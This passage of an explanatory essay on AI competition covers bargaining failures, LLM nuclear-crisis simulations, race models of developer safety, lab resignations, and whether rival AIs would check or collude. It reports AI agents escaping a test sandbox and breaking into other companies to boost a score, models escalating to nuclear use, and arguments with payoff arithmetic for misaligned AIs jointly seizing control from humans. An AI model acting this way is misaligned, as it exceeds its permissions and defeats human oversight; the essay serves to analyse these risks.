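A little overconfidence need not prevent a deal. If each side put its chances at 70 percent, each would demand 50, and an even split would still just satisfy both. A deal remains possible as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 140 percent. That margin comes from the cost of fighting, so if a fight cost each side only 5, the limit would fall to 110 percent. AI may well make some kinds of attack cheaper for whoever orders them, by replacing soldiers with drones or skilled hackers with software, and that would leave negotiators less room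 for error.

Each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can take the other's word for it. Proving its strength can also weaken a side. For example, if it has found a flaw in the other side's defence software, revealing the flaw would let the other side repair it. An obedient AI negotiator would be in the same position as a human one, because its owner wants good terms and it can often get better ones by bluffing.

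### Promises, threats and moving first

Two sides can agree about the odds and still fight if neither can rely on the other's promises. Suppose they are competing for something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. The odds are even today, so fighting now is worth 30 to each. But both know that in two years side A will be strong enough to win nine fights out of ten. Side B would then expect to gain 10 and lose 20 by fighting, so it would hand over everything rather than resist. A may sincerely offer B a permanent share of 40, which both would prefer to fighting now. But nothing will hold A to the offer once it is stronger, so B has reason to attack while the odds are still even.

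Rapid AI progress could produce many commitment problems. If a government thought that a rival's next generation of AI would overturn the military balance within months, the rival's promise of future restraint would do little to reassure it, even if it trusted the rival's present intentions.

Being able to make binding commitments would solve this problem but create another. Suppose A sets up its AI agents to start a fight automatically unless it receives 65, makes it impossible for anyone to call them off, and tells B. B can now choose between accepting 35 and a fight worth 30 to it, so it does best to give in. A gets 15 more than it would from an even split because it made itself unable to back down.

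B can reason in the same way, so each side wants to bind itself first. If both do so before hearing what the other has done, their demands add up to 130 and the fight begins, even though each side would now gladly take 50. People have bound themselves by burning bridges and making public vows, but they can usually find an excuse to retreat. A program can carry out a threat without hesitation, and a threat that made sense when somebody wrote the program may be ruinous by the time the program acts on it. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of multi-agent systems.

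### Would more capable AI remove these causes?

There is a good case for optimism. Two excellent forecasters with the same evidence should arrive at similar odds, and when both sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 100 percent, a deal always exists. AI systems might also exchange information in ways that people can't. Each side could submit its military secrets to a neutral program that reported only the likely winner and then erased everything else. Hammond and colleagues' survey lists mutual simulation, in which agents predict one another by running copies of each other, as a research direction. Reliable software contracts could let a rising power commit to being generous later. The solution for the ten firms is even simpler, because each would be 7 better off under an agreement that their agents could enforce.

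But each of these remedies works only if the parties want it and trust whoever built it. A company that shows rivals the code of its negotiating agent also shows them how to exploit it. A state with a secret advantage may prefer a risky negotiation to an honest one. Parties that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, which is presumably why the survey lists limits on commitment power as another research direction.

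Greater intelligence should help when agents empty a lake by mistake, or when opposing sides are both sure of winning. It does not by itself help the ten firms, because their calculations were already correct. In bargaining, the result probably depends on whether reliable ways to verify claims and promises arrive before reliable ways to make threats. We have no direct evidence on this, because nobody has yet observed two highly capable AI systems bargaining over stakes this large.

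### Faster than anyone can follow

Computer systems can quickly cause problems when they interact, as happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards.

US regulators published a joint report that autumn. A large fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. The extra trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

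The programs were far simpler than today's AI agents and did roughly what their owners had built them to do. No single program explains the crash. US prosecutors later said that a London trader's fake orders had contributed to it, and researchers still disagree about how to divide the blame. It remains the best real example of a large, sudden harm from the interaction of obedient systems. The damage was limited because the exchange could stop everything at once and the authorities could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but a missile strike could not be reversed this way.

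Regulators have since had time to adapt, but a legal problem remains. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026), the Oxford law student Lincoln Booth points out that separately controlled trading systems can each behave lawfully and still endanger a whole market if they rely on the same models or signals. Booth finds that UK and EU law covers much of this conduct, since firms' duties can extend to foreseeable interactions and trading venues can respond once the effects appear. The law does not clearly cover a crowd of such systems that no one could have identified before it emerged.

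The military equivalent is the "Flash War", a story Critch tells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries each develop AI to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. The story has two versions, and in both, one detector malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. In the first, both countries connect their detectors to weapons that retaliate automatically with everything they have. In the second, the malfunctioning detector misinforms the people watching its output, who are under public instructions to retaliate in full if they perceive an attack.

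Critch tells the story twice to show that the same disaster can follow whoever carries out each step. In both versions, terrible threats are used to deter terrible threats. Critch calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process" and gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Critch thinks some dangerous processes work like this, including one in which competition pushes companies to automate themselves. If so, correcting a single AI system would not stop the process, just as distracting one walker does not stop the group.

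Critch accepts that the Flash War is an accident, which better detectors would make less likely, but argues that a malfunction kills everyone only because the two countries distrust each other and have no way to calm a crisis. Slower wars would give peacemakers more time to step in.

Human operators may be a better safeguard than the second version of Critch's story suggests. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it to be false. But he had time to doubt the warning and did not treat it as an order, and a human check protects people only under conditions like those. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise rules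 out the first version of the story, but the second could still happen.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Several research groups have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. Rivera and colleagues published an early and much-cited set of these wargames in 2024. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

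In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's move until both had chosen.

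In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, the crisis reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. Eight of the available actions involved some concession, but no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves.

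Some of the games seem to illustrate bargaining theory. In one, Claude had almost won by turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out earlier nuclear threats as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. The models were generally decent forecasters. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale that runs to 1,000. Their predictions failed when an opponent with a long record of restraint suddenly had nothing left to lose.

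Payne also built accidents into the game. Any nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew that the escalation was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move that an accident turned into all-out war. In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. As in Critch's story, a malfunction was fatal because the two sides had already escalated so far.

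The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. The briefings also encouraged escalation. They described one leader as erratic and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios stated that the opportunity might not come again. Payne reports that models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in every game of this type, which is less surprising given that their instructions had mentioned such a window.

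But the rules can't be the whole explanation. Under the same rules, two copies of GPT-5.2 played one scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7.

The 95 percent figure also needs care, because a long game offers many chances to do something drastic. Payne's games involved about 31 separate choices on average. If each choice carried an independent 5 percent chance of nuclear use, about 80 percent of games would include it. Jensen and colleagues avoided this effect by asking for one decision at a time, with no opponent. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the countries and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of escalation scenarios, and nearly all of these choices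 were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

Those answers were unstable. When Jensen and colleagues gave a model the same escalation prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed 43 percent of the time. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included extra sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a crisis over Greenland, counting harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation along with military moves. All eight models escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, while a reminder of norms strongly reduced escalation.

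The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power that was already winning against a defenceless opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the prompt kept in English, it recommended a launch 37 percent of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent when told to reason in English. Five of the other models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Launching was always the winning move under Touchent's rules, and the prompt did not mention civilians.

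Simulations like these cannot show how likely a real war is. Their designers choose the rewards, the options and the wording, each of which can greatly change the results. A model may also treat the exercise as a game, and the prompt in Touchent's experiment called it one. Real governments have advisers, allies and citizens who would object, and Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic worry is that models will draft the options and assessments that tired officials choose from, and none of these experiments tested how officials would respond to such advice.

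The games do show that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it kept holding back. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was too timid to be dangerous. However, Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios, and newer models have since replaced all three that played.

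## How does competition between developers affect safety?

Developers start competing long before their AI systems interact in a market or a crisis. Pressure from rivals can lead them to test a model for less time and use less computing power to make it safe.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

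A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

No team in this model is reckless. A disaster costs the winner everything, so a team without rivals would always choose total safety.

### How much safety can the leader afford?

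Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is worth almost s − D. Overtaking pays only if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader therefore loses the race if it sets its safety above D/e. It has no reason to go lower, because that would only make its own project more likely to fail. So it chooses D/e, or total safety if D/e is more than 1:

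s = min(1, D/e).

When the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity (e) is 1, the highest safety level it can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, it can raise safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. At a safety level of 0.8, the second team would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5 from overtaking and only 0.4 from letting the leader win. At 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. Once e falls to 0.3, the leader can take every precaution without being overtaken.

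The more capable team wins in each of these cases, as it would if both teams had chosen total safety, so cutting safety only makes it less likely that the winner gets the prize.

### What happens when more teams join?

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With n teams, the best team's lead over the second-best is μ/(n + 1) on average, so the lead shrinks as the number of teams grows. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, so the largest possible difference in capability equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

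| Number of teams | Average lead | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 90% | 80% |

Halving the enmity makes the race much safer when there are two teams, but helps much less when there are nine. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because teams can then make up less of a gap in skill by cutting corners.

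The percentages assume a race with a single winner and precautions that reduce speed at a fixed rate, so they are not forecasts. But the direction of the effects is plausible under much looser assumptions.

### Can the teams know too much?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose total safety and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the chance is 33 percent. If each knows both, it is 42 percent.

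A team that knows nothing about either team's capability has an even chance of winning. If it accepts an extra percentage point of disaster risk, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it also runs that extra risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams learn that they can win only by cutting safety. Strong teams become more careful, so the main danger is that both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can discover that they are nearly equal, and then both cut safety.

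The ranking depends on how hostile the teams are. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the same formulas give a 56 percent chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when everything is public. The risk is still lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, but that condition is hardly realistic for companies, which know how good their own models are.

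### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so how much a small lead in score helps depends on how "decisive" the race is. A team that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, about 65 percent at 6, and almost always at 50.

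Low decisiveness makes teams careful, because giving up safety hardly improves their odds of winning. It also reverses much of the earlier result that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals who know each other's capabilities often find a large gap between them, and then they compete less. In the paper's main example, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness rises above about 6.

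Every team is less careful when the loser of a race can cause a disaster too, for instance by running a dangerous test before it drops out. A team that takes precautions gets only part of the benefit, because its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine the choices of the developer that is behind. When hostility between the rivals is moderate, or this developer has little capability, it will use a risky technology only after closing the gap. In a very hostile race, a bigger gap can increase the danger, because the laggard may take risks that it would avoid if it were level with the leader. The world may therefore not always be safest when one developer is far ahead.

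Developers can stop and wait as well as choose a level of safety. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that face a shared disaster, the risk of which rises as long as either firm keeps advancing. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. Both may keep going until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each suspects that the other would never stop.

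This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because a developer may speed up when it learns that a rival is close behind but slow down when it learns that the rival has paused. An inspector who can confirm that a company has stopped training will probably also learn how good its models are, so the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models firms that can pause and resume. If the danger is low, the firms race, and if it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

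*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common speed limit might reduce the risk of catastrophe. It models the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down only partially, and much of the benefit is lost.

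The three companies in Gan's model race because each hopes to win the prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates for all three. If they published every discovery immediately, neither reason would apply, because nobody could get ahead and each company's research would make every company's systems equally dangerous. They would then slow to the common pace. Safety audits do not have this effect in the model because a company still gains just as much from speeding up.

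Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies in the model chose that speed. The model therefore shows what a common rule could achieve if real companies are racing this fast, but it isn't evidence that they are. The result also depends on how quickly safety research produces results.

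### Are developers racing?

There is strong evidence that developers are moving fast. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, OpenAI began training a much more powerful successor to GPT-6 Astra on 28 August 2026, a few days before it released Astra itself. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that might exceed $1 trillion for OpenAI and approach $2 trillion for Anthropic. The companies stand to gain a lot of money from winning this race even if no AI ever becomes superintelligent.

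People inside the companies describe a position much like the one in the models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July. They asked the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development, and said that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing alone. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said publicly that they would favour a slower pace if everyone else slowed too.

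In September Amodei went further and called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026).

Such statements are easy to make, because a company that would never slow down could still promise to do so if all its rivals went first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

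The companies have also accepted some disadvantage by slowing down. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. But OpenAI began training the more powerful model about five weeks after the disclosure, so the pause was either short or partial.

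Faster releases alone do not show that developers have become careless. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code. A company with that much help writing code could release models faster without skipping any tests.

### Have they cut safety?

In the race model, a developer can lower its safety level by dropping a precaution it used to take, which would leave traces such as broken promises or smaller budgets. It can also lower its safety level by keeping all its precautions but building more dangerous systems before anyone has worked out how to control them. This could happen without any visible cut to its safety work.

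The clearest reported shortfall in safety resources was at OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. The team received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to a *New Yorker* report relayed by Tech Brew. Competition may explain this, since the same chips could train and run commercial models. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told the magazine that his "vibes" do not match much of traditional AI safety, so the company might have spent the computing power elsewhere even without a rival.

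The companies' written safety policies are more directly tied to competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling the most serious risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including announcing any adjustment publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its own policy that had applied regardless of what its rivals did, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

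These changes fit the race model well because they make one company's safety depend on how others behave. However, neither shows that a company later released something it would previously have held back. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure may also have been worth little from the start.

AI companies received low grades overall in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of summer 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company scored higher than a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. A monopolist might neglect the same problems because they are hard and distant, so the low grades don't establish that competition is the cause.

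### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Two employees of leading AI companies resigned publicly in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left in September, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

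Coxon had a financial reason to stay at Anthropic, since he told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have become his. According to the same interview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His testimony is therefore good evidence of competitive pressure, but his claim about its effect on safety is only a prediction.

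Anthropic had issued no corporate reply by 9 September, according to The Next Web, but individual employees did respond. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, supported Coxon's warning about the danger and wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, a researcher there, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's announcement.

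David Robinson's complaint is some evidence that speed has already reduced care at OpenAI. He spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an October essay, he said that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for caution (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and wanted AI companies to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant.

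Robinson objected above all to OpenAI's trial-and-error approach of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

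That reply does not fully answer him, since a company can improve its safeguards every month and still fall further behind the danger its systems pose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's own chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. This kind of lost safety does not show up in a budget, and it is harder to prove because it depends on how dangerous the next system turns out to be.

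### Why weak security makes slowing down costly

A developer that is ahead could in principle use its lead to proceed more cautiously. In his interview with Patel, Christiano worries that someone could steal that lead first. A company with weak security would then have to choose between continuing with a system it distrusts and watching a less careful rival do so.

In the race model, theft reduces safety by narrowing the lead. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. If a rival steals enough to reduce the lead to 0.05, the safety level falls to 0.05 and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 95 percent. The expectation of theft alone might discourage a pause.

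Christiano bases his view of security on recent events. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. By his account, they reached internal messages or shared code and could have copied most of the companies' work on algorithms; a hostile government could presumably do better.

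Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen, wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the results. An algorithm is easier to steal than a data centre, and a thief can use it to train other models. Better security would take perhaps six to 12 months to build. He admits that few people share his view.

The problem his proposal is meant to solve also makes it hard to adopt. A company that stopped working on algorithms while its competitors continued would lose part of its lead to protect the rest from theft. That could be worthwhile if theft is likely, but its managers would see the loss immediately and might never know whether they had prevented a theft. Christiano thinks a pause is reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agrees on one, but that agreement would not cover other developers.

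Gan's result that publishing everything would end the race does not apply to theft. A thief gets the leader's discoveries and keeps its own work secret, so it can still hope to win, whereas developers who all publish at once would have nothing to win by being first. Real publication would fall somewhere in between, since companies would keep some work back, and foreign rivals could read the rest without publishing anything.

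### Does caution have to lose?

Safety often does not slow developers down, although the race model assumes that it always does. Customers want agents that follow instructions and do not delete their files. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more capable models are usually better at doing what users intend, though the consequences can be worse when they fail. Anthropic has presented itself as the cautious company since its founding, and this has done little to deter investors.

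Buyers pay mainly for protection that benefits them. A developer's customers may value an agent that never damages their own systems, but care much less whether it attacks a stranger's software project to finish their task. They have even less reason to pay extra for research on a system that might escape control two years later. Competition should therefore push developers towards safety that protects their customers and away from safety that protects everyone else. A good record on everyday reliability would be weak evidence that a developer's systems are safe for other people.

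Another objection is that one careful developer with a clear lead might be better than a close race, since in the model a leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity can choose total safety. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public, after the model had found serious flaws in widely used software, looks like an example. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a leader that moves ahead and then waits for safety research to catch up.

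When several developers plan to race now and be careful later, as some people think a responsible developer should, each uses up its lead trying to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing shortens the time available at each level of capability. Developers hope that AI systems will help make their successors safe, but a faster race leaves those systems fewer months to do this work. Racing could therefore take up more valuable time than the resulting lead provides.

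A race between states adds secrecy to these problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Developers and governments act on what they believe about their rivals. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.3 and e = 0.5, so it could stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it will choose 0.2, which doubles the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 percent even though the rival has done nothing.

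Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case from the 1950s in which Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the contest. Instead, the US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, but it kept building and had more than a thousand by 1965. Similarly, Albert Einstein later said that he would not have supported the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

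AI shows signs of the same problem. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging may look like aggression to another.

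The objection to calling this a race has limits, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for customers whatever word people used. It applies best to claims that a particular rival will never slow down, which can be self-fulfilling. If the US government refuses to pause because it is sure that the Chinese government will not, it never finds out how the Chinese government would have responded to a pause.

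## Would rival AI systems check one another or join forces?

Competition can also protect people. Auditors catch dishonest companies, and opposition parties expose corrupt ministers, often for selfish reasons. Several writers hope that AI systems could restrain one another in the same way, so that if one lied to its user or tried to gain power, others would have a reason to report it. But systems that can watch one another may also be able to collude at the expense of the people relying on them.

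### How untrustworthy systems could check one another

The most developed version of the hopeful argument comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that researchers usually imagine very advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how an organisation could instead divide a large job among specialised systems. Some models would compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals. People would choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to find problems in it. Other agents would carry it out in small steps, while separate systems checked the work against the budget, the milestones and the law, and reported to people.

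Suppose a city uses this arrangement to build a flood barrier. If the system that designs the barrier hides a flaw for some purpose of its own, the deception fails as soon as one critic, cost estimator or inspector reports it. No single system has to be trustworthy, because the group can be more reliable than its members. Drexler concludes that people could safely use even superintelligent systems they distrust to work on AI safety.

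The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam applies a similar idea to the whole world in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many companies to compete, alongside freely downloadable models. Defenders could then find holes in their own websites with the same tools attackers use, and developers could use their AI systems to check one another's. In an earlier essay, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, he contrasts this messy world with one that depends on trustworthy people being the first to build a single perfect system.

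Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. MIRI does believe this, so Naam's case depends on his judgement about the risk of losing control of a single system. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, sees the appeal of a personal AI for everyone but warns that spreading powerful AI also increases the catastrophic risks from competition.

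*The Polarity Problem* gives another reason to prefer several systems. If there is only one superintelligence, the chance of a safe outcome is roughly the chance that it is aligned with humanity. If there are several, a critical mass of aligned ones may be enough, and people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

How much it helps to have several systems depends on how many of them must be aligned to keep people safe. Suppose each of five systems has a 40 percent chance of being aligned, independently of the others. If three must be aligned, the chance that people are safe is 32 percent, which is lower than the 40 percent chance with a single system. If two are enough, the chance rises to 66 percent. If all five developers use the same training methods, the systems may all turn out aligned or all misaligned, and having five of them would add little.

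*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) describes a formal method for the narrower problem of checking a model's answers. The method compares how likely several models are to give a particular answer. With two models, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most a fixed multiple of the safer model's chance. If the multiple is ten and the safer model would produce something dangerous once in a million answers, the pair does so at most ten times in a million, however bad the other model is. This works even when no person could recognise the danger. However, the method needs at least one safe model, and it may give no answer if the models' likely answers do not overlap.

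### Why systems with different goals might make a deal

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis accepts that advanced systems with different goals would have no loyalty to each other, but expects them to join forces anyway. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) Ruthenis compares humanity to a pre-industrial tribe visited by two colonial powers that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. But the two powers meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and understand each other much better. Over many meetings, the intended victim discovers the plot and makes a better counter-offer, and the two powers cheat the tribe together.

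Ruthenis argues that powerful parties can generally negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than they can with weaker ones. Very capable AI systems might have further advantages, such as reasoning so similarly that each could predict what the others would do, or being able to read each other's code and build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. Ruthenis finds these possibilities plausible but thinks the argument works without them.

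Two systems can have different goals and still share some interests. Suppose the resources both seek are worth 100 in total, and each system gets 2 while people remain in charge. If the two take control from people together, each gets 45 and the remaining 10 is lost. If they try and fail, people shut both down and each gets nothing. A system that reports the plot receives a reward of 9. It does better by joining only if the plot has more than a 20 percent chance of success, because 20 percent of 45 is 9.

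People could therefore discourage the plot by offering a larger reward or making success less likely. Ruthenis doubts that rewards would be enough, and compares them to offering two extra paperclips to a system that is dividing up a galaxy.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has two endings, and rival AI systems strike a bargain in both. In one, the leading American and Chinese systems both have goals that their developers did not intend. They propose a peace treaty under which both countries adopt a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. The governments expect it to keep the peace, but it serves a compromise between the two systems' goals, and people eventually die. In the other ending, the American system is loyal to its overseers, and the Chinese system makes a deal with it and betrays the Chinese government. The outcome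 for people in the scenario therefore depends on whether any of the systems acts on their behalf.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that AI systems might check one another and still act towards people like an unchecked government. The paper is responding to the hope, expressed in a book, for something like the checks and balances of the US constitution.

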